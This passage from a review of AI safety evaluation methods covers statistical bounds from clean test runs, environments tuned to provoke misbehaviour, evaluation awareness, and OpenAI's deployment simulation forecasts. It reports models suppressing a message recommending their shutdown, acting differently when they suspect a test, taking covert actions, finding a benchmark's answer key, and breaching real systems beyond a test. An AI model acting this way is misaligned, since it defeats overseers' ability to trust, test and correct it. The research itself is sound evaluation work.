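At a rate of 0.3%, 10 million conversations would include 30,000 cases of misbehaviour. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, so this figure is not a forecast. The bound means that if the rate were higher than 0.3%, fewer than 5% of tests of this size would find no misbehaviour. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%.

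Kaur calculated, for various true rates, the chance that a test finds nothing. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100.

| True rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

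At a rate of one in 100,000, even a test with 100,000 prompts would find nothing more than a third of the time.

Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results altogether. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps distinguish those two rates. A developer can use a modest test to show that a behaviour is uncommon. If the behaviour is so harmful that one case in 100,000 would be unacceptable, the developer needs other kinds of evidence as well.

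These calculations hold only for cases like the ones in the test. Suppose 2% of deployment conversations are of a kind the test never included, such as sessions that run overnight. The agent might misbehave in all of them. Even if the 1,000 clean runs represent the other 98% perfectly, the upper bound for deployment rises from 0.3% to about 2.3%. If the evaluator has no idea how large the missing share is, the clean test sets no upper bound on the deployment rate.

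### Repeated and similar tasks

The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Test authors often write a few templates and vary the names or wording, and evaluators often run each task several times. If the agent is honest on one version of a task, it will probably be honest on the next, so the second run adds less information than a new task would.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group of similar tasks and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. ρ is 0 when the runs are independent and 1 when every run in a group has the same result. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The table applies the correction to 1,000 runs with no misbehaviour.

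| Runs per group | ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 526 | 0.6% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 294 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the usual formula gives only a rough approximation, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. If no runs fail, the evaluator also can't estimate ρ from the test, because the results don't vary. The evaluator then has to use a value from a similar test in which some runs failed, or report the bound for several plausible values.

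*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, uses statistical models to break down the variation in scores and estimate how difficult each question is. An evaluator can use this breakdown to decide whether to spend the remaining budget on adding new tasks or repeating existing ones. New tasks are usually the better choice for a forecast about deployment.

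Reports can also mix up the unit they count. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts and reported that in four cases, or 1.2% of the prompts, a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is more useful for deployment, but readers can't calculate it from the card.

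A human expert who attacks a model with 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has made one attempt. Counting the prompts as 100 independent runs would make a failed attack look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

### Environments tuned to bring out bad behaviour

Some behaviours are so rare in ordinary tests that researchers deliberately look for situations that provoke them. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a large study from the UK AI Security Institute, did this with 11 simulated workplaces. It investigated what leads models to take "unsanctioned" actions, meaning actions that the people in charge would disapprove of. In one workplace, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and can suppress a message that recommends shutting the assistant down. In another, a user asks the assistant to send an urgent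 email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the researchers record whether the assistant fails to send it.

In the first versions of the workplaces, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the workplaces until it appeared, sometimes rewriting large parts or trying about a dozen modifications. They also used provocative conditions more often than mild ones. For example, 75% of runs had a conflict between the assistant's goals and the humans' goals. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and a judge model found unsanctioned behaviour in 132,669 runs (21%).

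That 21% does not estimate how often models misbehave outside the study. Even within the study, the rates depend on how many runs the researchers gave to each workplace. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in ten of the 11 workplaces. In the other, it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 678 of 2,248 runs. Those 678 runs are 9% of all GPT-5's runs, but its rate would be 2.7% if every workplace counted equally. Both figures are correct, but neither weights the workplaces by how often such situations would arise in a real deployment.

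This kind of selection doesn't undermine a claim that a behavior occurred at least once. GPT-5 did omit the incorrect decision from its review, however many versions the researchers tried beforehand. But the claim must match what the researchers saw. In the workplace with the urgent email, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of runs. The researchers read transcripts from the Claude 4.5 models and found that the models often asked the user for clarification first. The results therefore support saying that the model did not send the email, but not that it resisted its user.

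Claims about what raises or lowers the rate can survive too. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of the workplaces independently and at random, including threats to the AI, human oversight and the instructions in the system prompt. They then fitted the equation

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where b is a baseline for each model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature. An effect that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. Tuning a workplace to provoke bad behaviour raises b. If it leaves the effects of the features alone, the researchers can still measure those effects.

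That condition is an assumption, but the results give it some support. When goal instructions or goal conflicts clearly affected a model's rate of unsanctioned behaviour in a workplace, they raised it 92% of the time. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects. A report could therefore claim that goal conflicts made unsanctioned behaviour more likely in most of these workplaces where they had a clear effect. To estimate a deployment rate, it would also need the baseline rate in deployment, because doubling the odds raises a rate of 0.01% to 0.02%, but a rate of 10% to about 18%.

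Even comparisons can go wrong if researchers search for bad behaviour and then study the same cases in which they found it. Suppose they write 20 versions of a workplace in which the model faces a threat, and run each version 50 times. The true rate of bad behaviour is 2% in every version, with or without the threat. There is still about an 80% chance that at least one version will show bad behaviour in three or more runs, a rate of at least 6%. If the researchers pick the worst version, remove the threat and run it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 2%, and they may wrongly conclude that removing the threat lowered it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this mistake circular analysis. To reduce it, they tested their modifications on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, instead of only on the case they expected to be worst.

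A failed attempt to provoke bad behaviour can also be informative, depending on how well the method separates acceptable models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the attack instead succeeded against acceptable models 85% of the time, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. To use such evidence, the evaluator needs to try the attack on models already known to be acceptable or unsafe, and few developers report having done so.

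A clean result in a tuned workplace may not give a cautious upper bound for deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 never suppressed the message about its own shutdown in 326 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.9% for that workplace. If the workplace is more provocative than real work, the rate in real work should be lower still. But among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the Claude 4.5 models most often said they suspected a test. If that suspicion made Opus 4.5 more careful, its evaluation differential is negative, and the rate in real work could be above 0.9%.

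## When the model recognises the test

If Claude Opus 4.5 left the message about its own shutdown alone because it suspected a test, ten thousand more runs would give the same reassuring result. Evaluators can add banking tasks if a test lacks them, and can correct the weights if they weighted the tasks wrongly. But if being in a test is a cause of the behaviour, more runs can't remove that cause, which may be absent in deployment.

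People in psychology studies may also act differently because they know someone is studying them. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluation awareness to this "Hawthorne effect". The word "awareness" here implies nothing about consciousness.

### Four things called evaluation awareness

Researchers use the term for four things, which they measure in different ways:

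- A model can tell tests from real use if it sorts transcripts of the two better than chance when someone asks it to.
- It says so if it writes, without prompting, something like "this may be a test", either in its answer or in the reasoning that many models produce before they answer.
- It represents the difference internally if a researcher can read from its activations whether the input comes from a test.
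- It acts on the difference if its behaviour changes as a result.

Recognising a test makes the result misleading only if it changes how the model behaves. A model may be able to tell tests from real use when asked, yet never consider the question while it works. It may also act on a cue that it is being tested without mentioning the cue.

### How well models can tell

In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. As with the predictions about edited prompts, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models' scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

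Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. A question that works well with one model can work poorly with another, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest.

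These scores partly measure a reaction to style. In a separate experiment that used only transcripts from real use, all six models judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least test-like. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements.

How well a model recognises a test also depends on the format of the prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, recognised tests among 500 chat transcripts in the style of Needham and colleagues. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. They then used prompts in which a real request could look like a benchmark question and a test could look like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at recognising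 tests dropped to about chance.

An evaluator mainly needs to know whether models can recognise a particular test, and what gives it away. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated two possible causes of recognition, the task and the environment. To test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, they built software that imitates Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as a company might use it internally. A second model played the user and produced the tool results.

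To check the environment alone, the researchers summarised the tasks from their own staff's real Claude Code sessions and ran those tasks in the simulation. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from an evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could still tell simulated transcripts of the sabotage scenarios from real ones, because those tasks looked like tests even though the environment was convincing.

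Souly and colleagues argue that a forecast can still be accurate when the task itself makes the model suspect a test. If a company really gave the model such a task, the model would suspect a test there too, and would presumably behave the same way. This argument holds only for deployments that look the same to the model. A model with access to months of a company's genuine email and code would have much better evidence that the company was real.

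An evaluation of four models found no sabotage by any of them, but its report warns that the tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

### What models say and what their activations contain

In the same study, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Such rates depend on which versions of a conversation the evaluator counts, because the model running the test could rewind when the tested model voiced suspicion and try a different approach. Counting only the final versions would miss some of the suspicion, and Souly and colleagues measured the final versions and the full set separately.

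The rates also depend on how much a model writes. Li and colleagues cite work in which models without a reasoning stage mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but did not obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. A low rate of mentions is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

Discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion may not give a better forecast of its behaviour in deployment. Suppose the invented agent voiced suspicion in 100 of its 400 runs, and all 3 false reports came from the other 300. Discarding the 100 suspicious runs would give a forecast rate of 1%. But the agent may have recognised the test silently in many of the remaining runs. The 100 discarded tasks may also have been the most artificial ones, with fewer opportunities for a false report, in which case the suspicion made no difference.

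In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open-weight models' statements with their internal signals. They used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to build a probe, a simple detector that reads activations. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated real conversations from benchmark questions with a score above 0.7.

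Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers to questions from an honesty benchmark. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark about testing. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and a random direction in the activations predicted these remarks about as well. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the evaluation side, most of the models they tried this on mentioned tests more often. An internal signal can therefore influence a model's output even if it doesn't predict how the model will respond to a given prompt.

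The probe may also have detected topic or format instead of testing, since real conversations and benchmark questions differ in both. Nayan and colleagues had found that models often rely on format.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces one of the tools that did not help to predict the effects of prompt edits. Vishwarupe and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the tool's descriptions of Claude's activations suggested the model had recognised an evaluation in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

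That is a large gap, but benchmark problems differ from chats in many ways besides being tests. A comparison with customers' programming sessions would be more informative. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the decoded sentences can also be false, so a recurring theme needs independent confirmation.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

In research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models for deception, Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed models' reasoning about whether they were being tested. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, meaning actions hidden from the people in charge. As Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise the results, covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed such reasoning and less common when they introduced it. Training against covert behaviour had also made the models more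 aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

Other researchers found little effect, as reported in *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes their finding more narrowly, as showing that reasoning models hardly change what they do when they say that they are in a test.

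*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. The researchers took reasoning that contained a remark about being in an evaluation, kept or cut the remark, and had the model continue from there. When the remark treated the prompt as a capability test, the model refused in 45.5% of continuations with the remark and 45.7% without it. For remarks about a safety test, the rates were 74.6% and 73.5%.

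But cutting the remark often did not remove the suspicion. The models voiced it again in 61% of the shortened continuations in the capability group and 69% in the safety group. Among continuations where they did not, the paper estimates that the remark raised refusals by 0.8 percentage points in the capability group, which could be due to chance, and 3.9 points in the safety group.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Removing one sentence expressing recognition of the test shows the effect of that sentence, but the model may still recognise the test without it. The findings also concern different behaviours. A model may refuse to help build a bomb whether or not it suspects a test, since its training favours refusal in both cases. A model that would gain something by hiding an action has more reason to behave differently when it thinks it is being watched.

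Nayan and colleagues provide evidence that recognising a test and acting on it are separate. They compared measures of detection, behaviour and internal control across their models, and only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. In another experiment, they reworded prompts until models classified them worse than chance. Probes of the models' activations still separated tests from real use with a score above 0.98, so the networks contained information that their answers did not reflect.

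A model's score on a recognition benchmark is a poor substitute for measuring its evaluation differential. A model may be good at spotting tests and still behave the same way everywhere. A low score doesn't rule out a large differential either, because the model may react strongly to a cue it cannot identify when asked.

### When tests make a model look worse

Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark results as an upper limit on how safely a model will behave in use, but their experiments show that benchmarks can also understate safety. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without a sentence describing the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the added sentence was that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it was that the situation was real.

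Telling a model that nothing is at stake can make it misbehave more. One model, Qwen2-7B, complied about 30 percentage points more often when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical. If a model treats a test as harmless fiction, its misbehaviour there may overstate what it would do to real people.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that a test might also exaggerate the danger because the model infers that safety researchers hope to see something alarming, and provides it. The paper reports that models told in their system prompt that they were deployed still classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points.

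This shows that a label in the system prompt doesn't remove suspicion, but not that models misbehave to please researchers. When Baek and colleagues examined a model's activations, they couldn't tell whether it was misbehaving for that reason or deliberately scheming. Until someone can, an alarming result in an obviously artificial test is ambiguous.

Recognising a test can also make a model's capability score too low or too high. A model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous capabilities. Recognition can also raise a score, as in an Anthropic incident report that Vishwarupe and colleagues recount. While answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that they were unusually specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, then found the answer key and used it.

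The opposite mistake, taking something real for a test, can do direct harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were affected.

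Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. Paganini's (2026) *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* notes that they reacted differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. We can't tell from these cases how much the mistaken belief contributed to the breaches, because the exercise called for an attack and there was no comparison in which the models knew from the start that the targets were real. But the cases do give evaluators a reason to be careful with the explanation "it only did that because it believed it was a test", since a model in deployment may believe the same thing.

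### Could more testing settle the matter?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite behavioural test can distinguish an aligned model from every model that behaves well only when tested. The argument has three premises:

1. A test observes the model in a finite set of interactions.
2. A model's behaviour can depend on cues that indicate a test.
3. Two possible models, one aligned and one not, behave identically in every interaction that the test can contain and differently in some others.

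The two models would therefore be equally likely to produce any given test record. Scoring depends only on the record, so no scoring rule could distinguish the models, however many times the same test was run.

The first premise is plainly true. Santos-Grueiro supports the second with both an argument and an example. In the example, ordinary training was enough to teach a small Llama model to comply when the prompt clearly signals an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise.

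The conclusion follows almost directly from the third premise. It would follow even if models never recognised tests, because two models might differ on some topic that the test left out. The same reasoning applies to any finite set of observations. An engineer who has struck a thousand panes of glass can't rule out by logic alone that the next one will behave differently, but knows of no mechanism that would make it do so.

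Recognition matters here because it explains how a model could behave differently in tests and in deployment. A single cue could separate all the tests from all of deployment, so the difference need not be limited to a few unusual cases. The argument doesn't address how likely such a model is, and that question remains open. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and accepts that behavioural tests are still informative.

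The third premise also requires identical behaviour throughout the test, which is hard for a model that sometimes fails to recognise tests. Suppose an agent never misreports when it suspects a test and misreports 4% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of test runs, it will mistake about 40 of 400 runs for real work. The evaluator has about an 80% chance of seeing at least one false report. The test would probably reveal the problem but understate it, because the expected rate of misreporting is 0.4% in the test and 4% in a deployment where the agent never suspects a test.

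Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between the two settings:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any behaviour. I is the information, in nats, that the cues available to the model carry about which setting it is in, assuming that tests and deployment are equally common. If the cues identify the setting correctly 55% of the time in each setting, V can't exceed about 10 percentage points. At 90%, the limit is about 86 points.

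Making tests more realistic reduces the possible error, as long as the evaluator accounts for every cue the model could use to recognise a test. A model's accuracy when asked whether it is being tested may understate how much those cues reveal. Even limiting the error to 10 percentage points gives little assurance when the measured rate is 0.75%, because the deployment rate could still be nearly 11%.

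### "Had it not recognised the test"

To judge what a model would have done without recognising a test, we need to know why it would have failed to recognise it. There are several possibilities, and each holds different facts fixed:

- The evaluator built a more convincing test. The weights are the same, but the prompt or the tools are different.
- The model's reasoning happened not to raise the possibility. The prompt and the weights are the same, and only the sampling differs.
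- The model was worse at spotting tests. Its weights are different, so it may also be worse at much else.
- A researcher suppressed the internal signal of a test. The prompt and the weights are the same, but the researcher has altered the computation.

Evaluators usually have a more convincing test in mind and can run it. But if an unguarded password shows the model that it is being tested, removing the password also removes the temptation that the evaluator wanted to study.

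Suppressing the signal is attractive because it does not change the task. It can work well in a model built for the purpose. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations during a test, which made it behave as it did with real users. They could confirm this because they had trained the difference into the model and so knew how it should behave in deployment.

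With an ordinary model, nobody has that answer to check against. Feng and colleagues show what can go wrong. They compared reasoning models' activations in sentences that mentioned a test with those in the other sentences of the reasoning, and ranked the neurons (individual activations within a layer) by how much they differed. They fixed the 5,000 highest-ranked neurons at their average values from the other sentences. Before this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. Fixing randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

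Refusals of harmful requests also fell in QwQ-32B, the model studied most closely. They fell even in responses that had never mentioned a test, and the missing remarks about a test explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model refuses less when it doesn't suspect a test.

The same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. When Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved that contribution, the drop was about half as large, and remarks about tests stayed rare. Much of the original drop therefore came from weakening refusal itself. The rest may reflect weaker unspoken recognition of the test or some other side effect.

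An evaluator who reported the lower refusal rate as deployment behaviour would describe a third condition, a model with some of its refusal mechanism switched off, which no customer uses. Suppression could also misrepresent deployment if models sometimes suspect a test during real work, because a model that never suspects one would behave differently from the deployed model.

Evaluators can check an intervention meant to suppress test recognition by applying it to real conversations in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If the intervention works only by removing recognition, it should change little in these conversations. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests in them, the intervention is weakening refusal directly, and the refusal rate measured with it can't stand in for the rate in deployment.

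## Predictions of unobserved behaviour and how they turned out

Evaluators who worry that a model will recognise their tests can use real conversations instead of invented tasks, as OpenAI does in deployment simulation. The method forecasts how a model will behave after release, so OpenAI can later check the forecasts against what the model does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how the forecasts for three ChatGPT models turned out.

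### How a deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the list of behaviours and a grading prompt for each. A grader model applies the prompts, and the share of responses it flags is the forecast.
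5. After release, the same grader applies the same prompts to the new model's real conversations.

For example, if a user asked the old model three questions about tax, the simulation might keep the first two exchanges and have the new model answer the third.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. Their results for "deployment" therefore cover only some ChatGPT conversations.

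The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. For comparison, the researchers also made two simpler kinds of forecast. For one, they assumed each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For the other, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour from earlier models. This second kind covered only nine of the behaviours.

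### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, one of the nine behaviours rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). If we include smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. For all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

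Extremism accounts for part of the gap between the simulation's score of 12 and the hard prompts' 7. No model produced extremist content in response to the hard prompts, so the prediction from them was no change at each of the three releases, and it was wrong each time. On the other ten cases, the simulation scored 9 and the hard prompts 7. Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective, because the researchers simulated GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after OpenAI had released them.

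### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the rate forecasts. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
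|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast of a threefold rise in lying about tools was almost exactly right. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the measured rate tripled, to about 21 times the forecast.

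Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than assuming no change, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score depends on how improbable the observed counts were under the forecast, so a large error on a common behaviour, such as fabricated facts, worsens it a lot. Median error is a simpler measure, and for GPT-5.4 it was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

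The simulation's predictions were more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly to be expected, because assuming no change works well when little changes. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change a lot, so a developer can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

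### When the researchers made the forecasts

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at GPT-5.4's measured rates until the next day, so the team made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome.

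The first set of predictions, the only one made before the release, did not significantly beat either the previous model's rates (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13). Williams and colleagues later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made their own simulation method look worse. In the final analysis, the simulation beats the hard prompts' rate estimates on 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but they say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

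### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model for different conversations. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues took openings from GPT-5.4's own real conversations and had GPT-5.4 answer them again in the simulation. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

F / R = (F / S) × (S / R).

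F is the forecast, based on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. S is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own openings, and R is the real rate. Only the openings differ between F and S, and only the environment differs between S and R.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose F is 10, S is 20 and R is 15 per 100,000. The old openings halve the estimate and the environment inflates it by a third, so the forecast is two-thirds of the real rate. With the error from the old openings alone, it would have been half.

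For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Only new forecasts can show whether the fix worked, but a developer can look for such errors before a release by simulating the current model on that model's own conversations and comparing the results with the logs.

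For a typical behaviour, the rate also varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Even a perfect simulation would therefore predict a rate only for a particular period and version of the system.

### Did the model suspect a test?

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" often revealed that a transcript came from a test.

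The researchers then looked for "metagaming", the model's reasoning about how it is overseen or scored. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test runs. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

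These results are good evidence that replayed conversations remove the obvious cues. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. In a real forecast, the new model reads an older model's replies and might detect the difference in style.

### Agents and public conversations

Agents are harder to simulate because they may call tools hundreds of times and change files as they work. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model was then shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real. It picked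 the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to its real ones, which suggests that the environment was realistic. For the next model, GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misalignment in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't report what happened after OpenAI's staff began to use GPT-5.5, so this prediction remains unchecked.

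Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations to each of three newer models. Predictions based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, it may work less well for other companies' models.

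### What the simulation misses

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. New uses are also missing from old conversations, however many the developer replays. For example, if a new model can control a customer's accounting software and the old one couldn't, the old conversations contain no requests to do so.

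The ChatGPT simulations also stop after one response, so they can't show how a user would react or whether the model would give way ten messages later. The researchers say that in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 0.003% of responses, and their audit of real conversations found none. But in setting this threshold, they assumed that the audit would catch every new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, although the researchers already knew about that behaviour.

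OpenAI designed the method, ran it and judged the results, and outsiders can't repeat the main test without its private data. Using the same grader before and after release also hides some errors. If the grader missed half of all false claims both times, the forecast could match the later figure perfectly even though the true rate was twice as high.

### Asking the model what it would do

Asking a model how it would behave takes much less work than measuring its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well this works on nine evaluations with models from six companies. Each evaluation measured a behaviour under several conditions. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, across different exam subjects. Each model predicted its own rate under every condition, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the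 measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that they were useless for telling the conditions apart.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its measured rates under other conditions | +0.19 |
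| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
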